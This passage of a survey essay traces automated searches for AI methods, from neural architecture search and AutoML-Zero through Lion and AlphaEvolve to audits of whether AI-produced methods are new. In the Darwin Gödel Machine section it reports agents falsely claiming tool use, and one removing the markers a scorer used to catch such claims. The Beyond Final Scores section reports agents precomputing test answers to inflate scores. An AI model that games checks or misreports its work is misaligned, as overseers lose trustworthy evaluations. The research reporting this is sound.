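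Premise 1 barely constrains such a search, which takes in the CIFAR-10 images (about 1.5 billion bits uncompressed) and outputs a design of at most a few dozen characters. Searches of this kind stopped improving because candidates took a lot of computation to test or because the search space contained nothing much better, long before description length could limit them.

### Starting from school mathematics

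If most of the quality comes from the search space that people design, the natural test is to build less human knowledge into it. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, searched for complete learning algorithms using 65 operations of the kind taught by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a vector by a number. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. They did fix an outline of three functions. Setup prepares the memory, Predict computes a prediction for an example, and Learn updates the memory using the right answer. They also wrote the outer loop that runs these functions over the training examples.

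All three functions started empty. Evolution worked as in AmoebaNet, except that the random changes inserted, deleted or altered single instructions, or rewrote a whole function. To speed up testing, the researchers reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers and had the algorithms choose between only two classes. Each processor core could then test 2,000 to 10,000 algorithms per second, so an experiment running on 100 to 1,000 cores for five days could test between 10¹¹ and 4 × 10¹² candidates.

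It needed such numbers because good algorithms could be as rare as one in 10¹², even for a trivial task. Random search, which was competitive in the DARTS space, could not make enough progress here. Evolution could, because partly working programs scored better than useless ones and had descendants. Similarly, Avida's populations evolved their hardest operation only when simpler operations also earned a reward.

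On data labelled by other small networks, evolution rediscovered two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight in the direction that reduces the error. On CIFAR-10 tasks, it beat such a network by adding three techniques that researchers already knew: multiplying inputs together, rescaling the size of each learning step, and averaging the weights over time. These gains carried over to other image collections. When the researchers started from an existing algorithm and gave it few examples, evolution added something like dropout, which randomly disrupts a network during training so that it doesn't memorise the examples. When training had to be fast, evolution made the learning steps shrink over time.

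Engineers still use most of the techniques that AutoML-Zero found, but they already knew them. Its lasting contribution was its method, which showed that evolution can produce working learning algorithms from a set of operations that contains no learning algorithm. The experiments used tiny images in only two classes, though, and the best results were far simpler than the networks people were building by 2020.

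### Swish, a function people had already proposed

Most networks of the mid-2010s used the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. In *Searching for Activation Functions*, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017) looked for a better one. They supplied about 25 functions of one number (such as x², sin x and the sigmoid σ(x), an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) and ten ways of combining two numbers. The search applied a one-number function to each of two copies of the input and combined the results. Larger search spaces repeated this pattern and held about 10¹² functions. They tried every function in the small spaces and used a controller like Zoph and Le's to search the large ones. They scored each candidate by training a small image classifier with it for 10,000 steps.

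The winner, which they named Swish, was

f(x) = x · σ(βx)

where β is a constant or a number that the network learns. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised accuracy on ImageNet by 0.9 points in a small version of NASNet and by 0.6 points in a large hand-designed network. Ramachandran and colleagues compared this with the 1.3 points that a year of tuning and enlarging had gained in one family of image classifiers. The NASNet result is also a small case of one search improving the product of another, though people put the two together.

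Swish was one of the simpler functions in its search space. The available two-number combinations included σ(x₁) · x₂, so the search only had to choose βx for x₁ and x for x₂. A single application of the pattern allows about 6,000 functions, so specifying Swish takes less than 13 bits.

Swish was not new either. With β = 1 it is the same as the sigmoid-weighted linear unit (SiLU), which Stefan Elfwing and colleagues had proposed for reinforcement learning, as Ramachandran and colleagues acknowledged. The survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024) describes Swish as an adaptive variant of SiLU. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) presents it as the first activation function found by an automated search.

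Swish has been the most widely used of the designs these searches produced. In 2020 Noam Shazeer of Google tried several activation functions in the Transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each position of a text separately. He passed the input through two sets of weights, applied Swish to one result, and multiplied it by the other. He called this SwiGLU. Google's PaLM, Meta's Llama and many later language models adopted it. These models use Swish with β = 1, which Llama's published code calls "silu". They therefore use the version people had already proposed, inside a multiplying structure that people had also designed. The search contributed a test of the function against many alternatives on the same task, which persuaded others to use it.

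### Searches that began with the Transformer

In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le used an evolutionary search to look for a better Transformer. They started from the existing architecture, included convolutions and other known layers among the available options along with the Transformer's own, and scored candidates on English-to-German translation. The resulting Evolved Transformer combined convolutions with attention, which lets a Transformer use information from other positions in the text. They reported that it matched the original's quality with 37.6% fewer weights.

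*Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000 on 200 of Google's TPU chips. The paper describes a DARTS-style method that cost about $1,250 per run on eight GPUs and did slightly better in three of four tests. Google used the Evolved Transformer in its 2020 chatbot Meena, but the large language models that followed stayed closer to the original Transformer.

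David So and a larger group tried again in 2021 with smaller building blocks, the elementary operations of TensorFlow. Their search again began from the Transformer, and they scored each candidate by how well it predicted text after a fixed amount of training. The search produced Primer, and they attributed most of its gain to squaring the output of ReLU and adding a small convolution inside the attention layers. They reported that at 500 million weights Primer reached the same quality as an earlier Google design with a quarter of the training computation. The squared ReLU is still in use, for example in Karpathy's nanochat, but the convolution never became standard. An engineer can add either change by hand in a few lines, which is probably why one of them stayed in use longer than the architecture as a whole.

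### Lion

An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to a network's weights. The usual choice for large models has been Adam or a variant. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient (the direction and steepness of the error) and a running average of its square, which it uses to scale each change.

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) treated the choice of optimizer as a search over short programs in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. Three members of the team, Liang, Real and Le, had worked on AutoML-Zero, which started evolution from an empty program. The new search started from a variant of Adam and used about 3,000 TPU-days. The researchers then removed redundant instructions from the winning program by hand and named the result Lion.

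Lion mixes the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign of the result. Each step then moves every weight up or down by the same amount, apart from a slight shrinkage called weight decay. *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) notes that Lion needs less memory than Adam because it doesn't store a running average of squared gradients.

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised accuracy on ImageNet by up to two points and cut the computation for one kind of pretraining on images by up to a factor of five. On language models, Lion did about as well as Adam or somewhat better. They also found that the improvement was small or not statistically significant in some settings, and larger when each training step used more examples. Google put Lion into the system that predicts clicks on its search advertisements. Lion hasn't replaced Adam and its variants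 for training language models, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether an optimizer discovered on small tasks will work in full-scale training.

Lion is a shorter program than the optimizer the search started from, yet on several tasks it trains better networks with less computation. This counts against premise 3 of the numbered argument. Lion also stores less information than Adam and uses fewer steps, so its shortest description is unlikely to be much longer than Adam's.

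### Premise 2 within a fixed search space

Zoph and Le's controller had two layers of 35 units, which comes to about 20,000 weights if its inputs were about as wide as its layers. The best network it helped to produce had 37.4 million weights. The controller wrote only a short design for that network. A training program written by people then set the weights, starting from random values and using 45,000 images. For the weights, premise 2 fails for the same reason as it does in language models.

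For the design itself, premise 2 is close to true. People chose the search space, the training recipe and the score, and the search added between a dozen and a few hundred bits. A defender of the argument could fairly say that the NASNet cell was already in the space that Zoph and colleagues defined, but would still have to explain why choosing among 10¹⁸ designs doesn't count as building a better system. These searches produced better networks, and in one case a better optimizer, without adding significant complexity to the designs.

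The objection is stronger as a claim about novelty. A search over a fixed list of known components can only recombine them. NASNet's 13 operations all came from published networks, and the multiplication in Swish was on the list given to the search that found it. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real and colleagues criticized earlier work on these grounds, arguing that components designed by people bias a search towards algorithms designed by people. Removing those components makes the search harder. Ramachandran and colleagues described this trade-off for activation functions, where a space that is too narrow contains nothing new and one that is too wide is difficult to search.

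Recombining known parts can still be useful. Earlier optimizers had used both running averages and signs, but people had not settled on Lion's particular rule for combining them. Even a small set of operations, such as AutoML-Zero's 65, can express methods that nobody has written down. AutoML-Zero's main obstacle to finding them was the number of candidates that a processor could test in five days.

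However, a search can't add an operation that its proposals never include. Avestimehr and colleagues proved the same limit for loops of generation and verification. From 2016 to 2023, people widened the search spaces, moving from filter sizes to cells, from cells to TensorFlow's elementary operations, and from architectures to optimizers. After each search, they decided what the next one could change. A language model that writes its candidates as ordinary code doesn't need a predefined list of allowed changes.

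## Experiments in which language models write new algorithms

From 2023 on, researchers have used language models to write the candidate programs in searches for new algorithms. People supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The search then repeats four steps.

1. The system picks a few of the best programs so far and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
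2. A language model proposes a change to one of them, written as ordinary code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
4. The system stores the program and its score, so that later prompts can draw on it.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection, with the model producing mutations and the evaluator measuring their fitness. In late 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which used the loop on mathematical problems. Angelica Chen, David Dohan and David So applied it to neural architectures the same year.

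In principle the search space is every program the model can write, but the method works because the model makes some programs far more likely than others. AutoML-Zero, which changed programs at random, had to test at least 10¹¹ candidates per experiment. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch used millions of proposals and AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. The problems differ, so the figures don't measure progress, but they do suggest that the model supplies much of the information. As in the architecture searches, picking the best of a few thousand candidates supplies only a dozen or so bits, while fifty lines of code take up about 16,000 before compression. Repeated rounds of selection supply more, but much of a successful program must still come from the starting code and from what the model learned in training.

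Language models also tend to propose ideas that are familiar from their training text, which makes unusual programs harder to find. In an example Novikov and colleagues use to illustrate their method, a model asked to improve an image classifier adds layers and replaces the optimizer Adam with AdamW, a common variant. Their real search for matrix algorithms produced the same replacement, along with less ordinary changes.

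### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

FunSearch changed a single Python function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole files of several hundred lines and spend hours testing each version. AlphaEvolve used two Gemini models, a fast one to generate many proposals and a stronger one to generate occasional better ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method needs 64 multiplications for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed that two 2×2 matrices need seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks, so his method can be used on the grid of blocks and again to multiply the blocks themselves, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may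 include the square root of −1).

The language models rewrote a program that searches for such methods, and that program found this one. The starting version was a standard program that begins with random numbers and adjusts them step by step until they describe a correct method. The evaluator ran each new version from several random starts and recorded the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it did so. It also rounded the numbers to integers or half-integers to make the result exact. After 15 changes, the program had a new optimizer, noise added during the search, a penalty for numbers far from integers or half-integers, and a step that randomly replaced some values to encourage exploration. The evolved programs improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes but only matched it for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices.

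Novikov and colleagues called the 4×4 result the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* objected that this is misleading, because Shmuel Winograd had published a method that uses only 48 multiplications in 1968, a year before Strassen's paper. Abraham Waksman reduced the number to 46 in 1970. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) had already mentioned Winograd's method when DeepMind released AlphaTensor, an earlier system for the same problem.

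These older methods assume that ab = ba, which holds for numbers but not for matrices, so they can't be applied to a grid of blocks and then again inside each block. Novikov and colleagues had acknowledged this in a footnote. Their claim is correct for methods that can be applied repeatedly, as Strassen's can.

Davis (2025) also objected in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that multiplying real matrices might take anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications, because one complex multiplication takes three real ones. Within the month, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this problem in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, with a version that uses only rational coefficients.

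| Method for two 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Works on blocks |
|---|---|---|
| School method | 64 | Yes |
| Winograd, 1968 | 48 | No |
| Strassen applied twice, 1969 | 49 | Yes |
| Waksman, 1970 | 46 | No |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 48, complex | Yes |
| Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 48, rational | Yes |

The new method, applied repeatedly, can multiply two 1,024×1,024 matrices with about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. But according to a count on MaplePrimes, one 4×4 step takes 1,264 additions, compared with 318 for Strassen's method, or 132 after simplification. The school method is usually fastest on real computers because it uses memory well. The result is therefore a modest advance in mathematics with little practical use so far.

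It also shows that description length has little to do with how hard a method is to find. A 48-step method of this kind is a list of 2,304 coefficients. A program of a few dozen lines could try every combination of half-integers in a fixed order, check each one exactly, and print the first that works. The algorithmic complexity of that method is therefore far below that of any language model. Nobody had found one because the brute-force program would take far too long to run, and AlphaEvolve contributed a search fast enough to succeed.

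### Other problems and the human share

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way to arrange 593 non-overlapping spheres in 11 dimensions so that they all touch a central sphere of the same size. The previous record was 592, and the proven upper limit is 868.

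People chose AlphaEvolve's problems and wrote its evaluators, with advice from mathematicians including Terence Tao. For some matrix sizes, the results improved when the researchers put their own ideas into the starting program. Davis pointed out that the researchers did not publish the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to set a record, or the human time, computation and number of attempts that each success took. Without this information, we can't say how much of the work the system did.

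Groups outside Google have since built versions of the loop. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine test problems, so the method evidently doesn't depend on Google's private code.

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and tested it on the matrix problem to see which parts mattered. Results got worse when every prompt contained only the original program, and when a single small model replaced the mixture of models. FunSearch had gained nothing from larger models. The difference matters for recursive self-improvement because a better language model now improves the search for algorithms.

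### Faster training for the next Gemini

AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models that writes its proposals. Of the cases in this section, this is the most direct example of a system improving how its successors are trained.

Training a large model consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which the software splits into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers had written a heuristic, a rule of thumb in code, to choose the size. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve to improve this heuristic for one important kernel (a routine written for a particular chip) and scored each version by its running time on real chips. They collected realistic matrix shapes from users, used half of them in the search and tested the result on the other half.

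The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues write that the search took days instead of the several months engineers would have needed. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reports a saving of weeks of expert effort.

These two percentages imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save no more than that. The heuristic doesn't change what the kernel computes. A model trained with it would learn the same things in slightly less time, and the developers could use the time saved to train a little longer. Ten successive gains of 1% would cut training time by just under 10%. The Gemini models that wrote the heuristic had already been trained, so only later models can benefit. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that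 each round of this feedback takes months.

AlphaEvolve changed other parts of Google's computing in the same way. Its rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres is one line of arithmetic. If a job needs a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and a fraction m of its free memory, the machine scores

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. A machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 90% of the processing power and 10% of the memory scores −10.1, because the job would leave behind memory that no other job could use. Google reports that this rule recovers 0.7% of its computing capacity. For AlphaEvolve's simplification of a chip circuit, the gain was smaller than it sounds, since Google's standard design tools also caught the unnecessary bits.

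Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of Google's TPU chips. It also reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest Transformer models. These are company claims without technical detail, and most concern speed rather than new kinds of learning.

In each case, people fixed the task, the evaluator and the code around the marked section, and AlphaEvolve changed the algorithm inside it. Google's use of the kernel, the scheduling rule and the circuit tests them at the largest scale. None of the three required a program longer than AlphaEvolve itself.

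### Algorithms for learning and playing games

Making a known method faster does not show whether a machine can find a better way to learn. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed that question in a 2025 *Nature* paper, without using a language model.

In reinforcement learning, a learning rule turns a record of an agent's actions and rewards into targets for what the agent should have predicted and done. People had always designed the most successful rules. Oh and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network. Each agent produced its choice of move and some extra predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. The rule network took these outputs and the rewards over a stretch of play and produced a target for each output. The researchers trained many agents this way and adjusted the rule network's weights so that agents learning from its targets earned more reward.

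The best rule took about 600 million steps of play per game to find, the equivalent of three standard training runs. It beat all existing rules on a standard set of 57 Atari games and did better than published methods on other games that were not used in the search. People chose both networks' architectures, the games and the aim of earning reward. The search set the rule network's weights, so the rule is not a readable formula. It was tested on games, not on training language models.

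Like AlphaZero's training, the whole search has a short description. The 57 Atari cartridges together hold about a megabyte or less, and the researchers' code is not long. Computation produced nearly everything else in the rule. A system with few bits of outside information therefore produced a better learning rule than people had designed, which counts against premise 3.

Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used AlphaEvolve to look for a search procedure that plays any game well from its rules alone. They started from Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations of a game and keeps statistics about them in a growing tree. AlphaZero uses a version of it called PUCT.

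The researchers divided the procedure into eight functions. Five of them, including the one that decides which branch to explore next, are the same for every game. The other three contain knowledge about a particular game, such as how to estimate who is ahead. Language models wrote all eight in C++.

A mediocre search can look strong when it has an accurate guess to work with. So the evaluator compared each candidate search with PUCT, giving both the same game knowledge:

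(candidate's payoff − PUCT's payoff) / (best possible payoff − PUCT's payoff)

If the best possible payoff is 1, PUCT averages 0.2 and the candidate averages 0.6, the score is 0.5, because the candidate closed half of the gap between PUCT and the best payoff. As the population improved, the system froze its best player and made it the next opponent. Automatic checks rejected programs that looked at an opponent's hidden cards.

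Li and colleagues tested the evolved procedures in more than 400 environments against 15 established versions of tree search, with equal computation. They ranked near the top in independent runs, including on games outside the training set. One evolved procedure came first in all four groups of tests, but the researchers had chosen it as the most consistent of several runs. When paired with neural networks whose weights stayed fixed, the evolved procedures were only competitive with the established ones.

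People fixed the tree-search framework in this study, so the new procedures are all variations within it. That space is narrower than ordinary code but much wider than the lists in earlier searches. The study covers many games, but it measures only how well a search uses a trained network, not whether the search would help train a stronger one.

### Neural architectures without a human search space

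In ASI-Arch, which Yixiu Liu and colleagues presented in July 2025, language models tried to improve the architecture of language models by searching for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares every position in a text with every earlier one, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention only doubles the work, but models that use it usually predict text less accurately.

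The system proposed a design, wrote the code, fixed its own errors, trained the network, and recorded what it had learned for the next round. People gave it DeltaNet, a strong human design, as a starting point, along with notes from about a hundred papers. It ran 1,773 experiments over 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 designs that Liu and colleagues described as the state of the art in linear attention. Each experiment used about 11 GPU-hours on average, enough only for very small models. Even the follow-up tests of the best designs used models with at most a few hundred million weights, so the claim still needs a test at the size of current language models.

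ASI-Arch doesn't separate what the language model contributes from what repeated testing does. Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, built their system, AgentNAS, to measure this. It works in three stages:

1. A language model proposes up to eight networks at a time, along with a training recipe for each. The system trains them briefly and reports the scores, and the model tries again, for up to 160 networks. The best one becomes the seed.
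2. The model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternative modules for each.
3. An ordinary evolutionary search, the method behind AmoebaNet, looks for the best combination, testing up to 160 more networks.

The language model wrote a search space of twenty slots with eight options each. This allows about 10¹⁸ designs, as many as the DARTS space, which people built by hand. Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 17 tasks. The table gives the error rates, in percent, on five of them.

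| Task | Best published | Model's seed alone | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | 19.4 | 16.7 | 15.5 |
| The same, projected onto a sphere | 48.2 | 45.1 | 38.7 |
| Identifying languages | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Tiled photographs | 7.7 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| Outcomes of chess games | 31.2 | 33.8 | 31.4 |

The seed alone beat the best published result on 10 of the 17 tasks, and the complete system did so on 11. The search improved the seed on 15 tasks, though in some cases by almost nothing. On the spherical photographs, the search gained more than twice as much over the seed as the seed had over the best published result. Jeong and colleagues conclude that the language model improves designs quickly and then stalls, while a systematic search can still find good combinations of its parts.

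Two checks make these results more convincing than most earlier ones. For seven tasks, the researchers hid the subject and told the model only the shapes of the data and the scoring method. The model could inspect the data, but it worked out the subject only for the chess task. Separate controls indicated that most of the gain came from the architecture, whereas training recipes had mattered more in Yang and colleagues' 2019 study of architecture searches. However, the main results come from one run per task, and each network had to fit on a single graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory. All five language models the researchers tried designed good seeds, but the weaker ones sometimes failed to write a usable search space.

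Premise 2 has less support here than in the earlier searches. People wrote the prompts, the limits and the three-stage procedure, but the components and their arrangement came from a model that had learned them from published research.

### Proposals that follow the literature

That dependence on published research is a weakness if the best design is unusual. Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* that language models keep proposing a narrow set of patterns from their training data. Their method, LLMasTool, leaves fewer decisions to the model.

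A fixed program first collects modules from existing source code. It represents each network as a tree, with the whole model at the top and single settings at the bottom. A second program then chooses the kind of change, such as swapping or inserting a module, and records which kinds have worked. It initially gives each kind an estimated even chance of success. If one kind produces three improvements and one failure, its estimate rises to about two thirds and the program tries it more often, though it still makes some choices at random.

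The program also controls how much it relies on the language model. One type of prompt calls for the model's judgement, another instructs it to go against what it knows, and a third leaves it almost nothing to decide. The model fills in the remaining details so that the network runs.

Yoshimura and colleagues report gains of 0.69 to 2.68 points over earlier searches on three sets of small images. On one of these sets, some earlier methods had already come within 0.01 points of the best design in the benchmark's fixed space, so any further progress there required leaving that space. Yoshimura and colleagues also found that relying less on the language model could produce better architectures. The tests were small, and people chose in advance the five basic kinds of change and the source code to draw on. Studies that grade novelty would be needed to tell whether the resulting designs contain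 anything new or only new combinations of collected modules.

### Ten weeks of architecture research

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single language model do all the work of improving an image network. The network's attention compares channels (the features it computes), never positions in the image. The usual techniques for image Transformers don't suit this design, so the agent could not simply copy a known method.

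The agent changed one thing at a time, trained the network, and wrote down its reasons and the result. It kept each change that improved the score and undid the others. Over about ten weeks, it tested around a hundred ideas and used about 2,400 GPU-hours.

One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, and dozens of experiments after it made little progress. Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and let it change more of the code. They made several changes at once, so the study doesn't show which one helped, but the underlying model stayed the same throughout.

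Safdar and Saadeldin blame much of the agent's caution on the rule of keeping only immediate improvements. If one change lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and another by 0.1, but the two together raise it by one point, an agent that tests them separately will discard both. The agent also became more cautious after bold ideas failed, and it tended to return to familiar papers.

The agent made every technical choice itself, but people set the question, the budget and the working method, and stepped in when it stalled. At one point they asked for bolder ideas and listed five examples, and the agent later tested versions of all five. By the end it had rediscovered several known results and overturned one standard design choice for this unusual kind of network. On ImageNet, the largest test, the network was usable but fell short of the best existing ones.

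Safdar and Saadeldin stress that this is one run of one agent on one problem. It still fits with AgentNAS, where a language model also made fast progress at first and then needed a different procedure to continue.

### Systems that change the proposer

None of these searches changes the language model itself. Novikov and colleagues suggest training the next model on AlphaEvolve's results, which would let the discoveries improve the model that makes them. *From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) describes a small version of this. A language model with about 7 billion weights wrote image networks, and the researchers trained each one for a single pass through the data. They added designs that scored above 40% and differed enough from earlier ones to the model's training examples, retrained the model, and repeated the cycle 22 times.

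The average score rose from 28% to 49%, and the share of networks above the threshold from 2% to 93%. Simple hand-made networks reach 35–45% under the same conditions. The loop kept the original examples, which still made up about four fifths of the final training set, and it had an outside test. The experiments on model collapse suggest both safeguards. Even so, progress stopped after about 18 cycles. The share of programs that ran at all rose and then fell to 42%, slightly below where it began. Khalid and colleagues measured only the first pass of training and do not claim that the networks would beat human designs after full training. The system improved at one narrow part of designing AI, which is less than improving its general ability to make successors.

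An agent can also change the code around a language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues presented in 2025, takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but replaces proofs with tests. It starts with a simple programming agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, and that agent studies its failures and changes its own code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works. Agents with mediocre scores stay available as parents, so the search can return to a change that helps only later, which is impossible under the keep-or-undo rule.

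After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On a second set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves more precise tools for viewing and editing files, ways to compare several solutions, and a record of earlier attempts. These changes also helped when the researchers ran the same code with other language models.

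The language model's weights never changed, and people fixed the archive, the selection of parents and the tests in advance. So the agent improved its own program but not the process that selected improvements. The extra code is also tiny compared with the weights.

One experiment showed why agents must not be able to change the tests that score them. The agents sometimes claimed to have run a tool when they had not, and the researchers rewarded them for doing this less. One agent got a perfect score without becoming more honest, by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

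## Audits of whether AI-produced methods are new

A benchmark score measures how well a method works, but judging whether the method is new requires comparing it with earlier work. Researchers ask human raters, measure the method's distance from known work, or have a language model compare it with papers from a literature search, and each approach is prone to different errors.

### How the judgements go wrong

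Automated methods are judged against human raters, who often disagree. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three trained annotators grade 300 attempts by AI agents at machine-learning problems, from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). Their agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their task was fairly easy, because they compared each attempt only with the same agent's earlier ones.

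Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, asked two annotators with graduate training whether a peer reviewer had really disputed a paper's novelty. The annotators agreed on 81 of 100 cases, compared with about 50 expected by chance. They agreed on the type of dispute in only 52.

An easier way to check whether a method is new is to measure its distance from known methods. A program converts a description of each method into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then finds the nearest known method. The distance reflects wording and subject matter as well as ideas. In Bhushan and colleagues' test, distance to the nearest earlier attempt had a correlation of 0.64 with the human grades, compared with 0.73 for grades from the language model GPT-5.

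### Testing novelty checks against the published record

Many AI research systems use a novelty check to decide which ideas to pursue. Liu and colleagues tested seven of these checks on ideas whose novelty they could establish from publication dates. The checks that needed a language model all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ended in January 2026.

As known ideas, the researchers used 95 ICML 2026 papers that had first appeared after March 2026. Sonnet rewrote each paper as a research proposal in four ways, from simply changing "we did" to "we propose" up to a complete restructuring with a different starting point. This gave 380 disguised copies. Each check compared a copy with about 20 papers, including the original, and should have rejected it. When the researchers took the original out of the list, the check should have accepted the same proposal.

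For new ideas, Sonnet generated 3,000 proposals from 30 papers published in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 then looked for proposals with at least one contribution found in papers after March 2026 and none found in the earlier papers it checked. It identified 407, and the researchers used 400 of them.

| Check | Copies rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed | Later-published ideas rejected |
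|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by Chenglei Si and colleagues | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ARC | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second AI Scientist had no pass mark, so the researchers set one. ARC, which compares keywords and titles without a language model, detected most copies that changed only the voice but none that were reworded more thoroughly.

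Si's filter rejects a proposal if any one of the five closest papers seems to address the same problem with the same approach. If each comparison had an independent 10% chance of a false match, the filter would reject 41% of new ideas.

ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check, splits a proposal into a few claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how far each earlier claim covers the new one. A language model then judges the proposal as a whole, so a proposal can pass even if one of its claims is familiar. When the researchers changed the rule to reject any proposal whose central claim seemed familiar, the check caught all 380 copies but rejected 57% of the later-published ideas.

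A small manual audit weakens ClaimNov's result. Annotators compared each of 45 of the later-published ideas with 20 earlier abstracts and judged only 28 new, though this figure is uncertain because only one person judged each idea. ClaimNov accepted all 17 ideas that the annotators considered already done and rejected two of the 28 they considered new. It seems to be good at spotting disguised copies but poor at spotting ideas that someone else had reached in a different form. Of the 45 ideas, ClaimNov would count 43 as new, the first AI Scientist's check 23 and Si's filter four, so an estimate of how often AI produces something new would depend heavily on the check used.

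The test set also gives evidence of how often AI's ideas are new. Correcting for how they chose the 45, Liu and colleagues estimate that 60% of the later-published ideas were new. If that rate applies to all 407, about 8% of the 3,000 proposals were new and were later published by researchers, at least in part. However, an idea that several people reach independently may be an obvious next step.

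### Sorting 252 solutions

In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) classified working programs instead of proposals. They gave seven language models 36 tasks in developing models, speeding up software, writing code for graphics processors and solving puzzles. Each task came with a deliberately poor starting program, a limit of 2 to 12 hours and an automatic test that scored the result from 0 to 1 relative to the starting program and an expert's solution. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept the best-scoring attempt, which left 252 solutions from 756 runs.

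Claude Opus 4.8 then read the code changes, the edit history and the agent's journal, and put each solution into one of eight categories, including adjusting settings, replacing a naive method with a textbook one, stacking several known techniques, exploiting the test, and taking a novel approach. The researchers told the model to choose a less flattering category whenever it was unsure about novelty, and they checked every solution it labelled novel.

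Stacking known techniques was the largest category for every model, with 111 solutions (44%). Only three (1.2%) remained novel after the manual check:

- GLM-5.2 designed a reversible circuit, one whose inputs can be worked out from its outputs, that compares numbers without using spare bits.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how the parts of the picture move and then correcting what was left over.
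- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image network's accuracy by flipping as few bits as possible, and found a small group of bits in its rescaling layers that the whole network depends on.

Li and colleagues note that none of the three introduced a new basic technique. Each recombined familiar parts in a way that the standard approach to the task would not suggest.

Sixteen solutions (6.3%) exploited the test, eight of them by GPT-5.5. The agents couldn't edit the tests, but they could exploit them by predicting them. In one example from the instructions, an agent had to compare a million pairs of strings quickly. It worked out how the test generated the random strings, computed all the answers before the timer started, and then looked them up. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote down a similar trick as a lesson from one task and used it on another, where its score rose by 0.62 though the calculation was no faster.

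Three is probably an undercount. The researchers did not recheck solutions that the judge had called ordinary, and they did not classify the 504 lower-scoring runs, which may have included more unusual attempts. The tasks also had known good solutions, so an agent could score well without inventing anything. An engineer who solved them in the usual way would also have been classified as ordinary. Because the researchers did not classify any human work, we can't tell whether people would have produced three novel solutions in 252 or thirty.

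### People on the same scales

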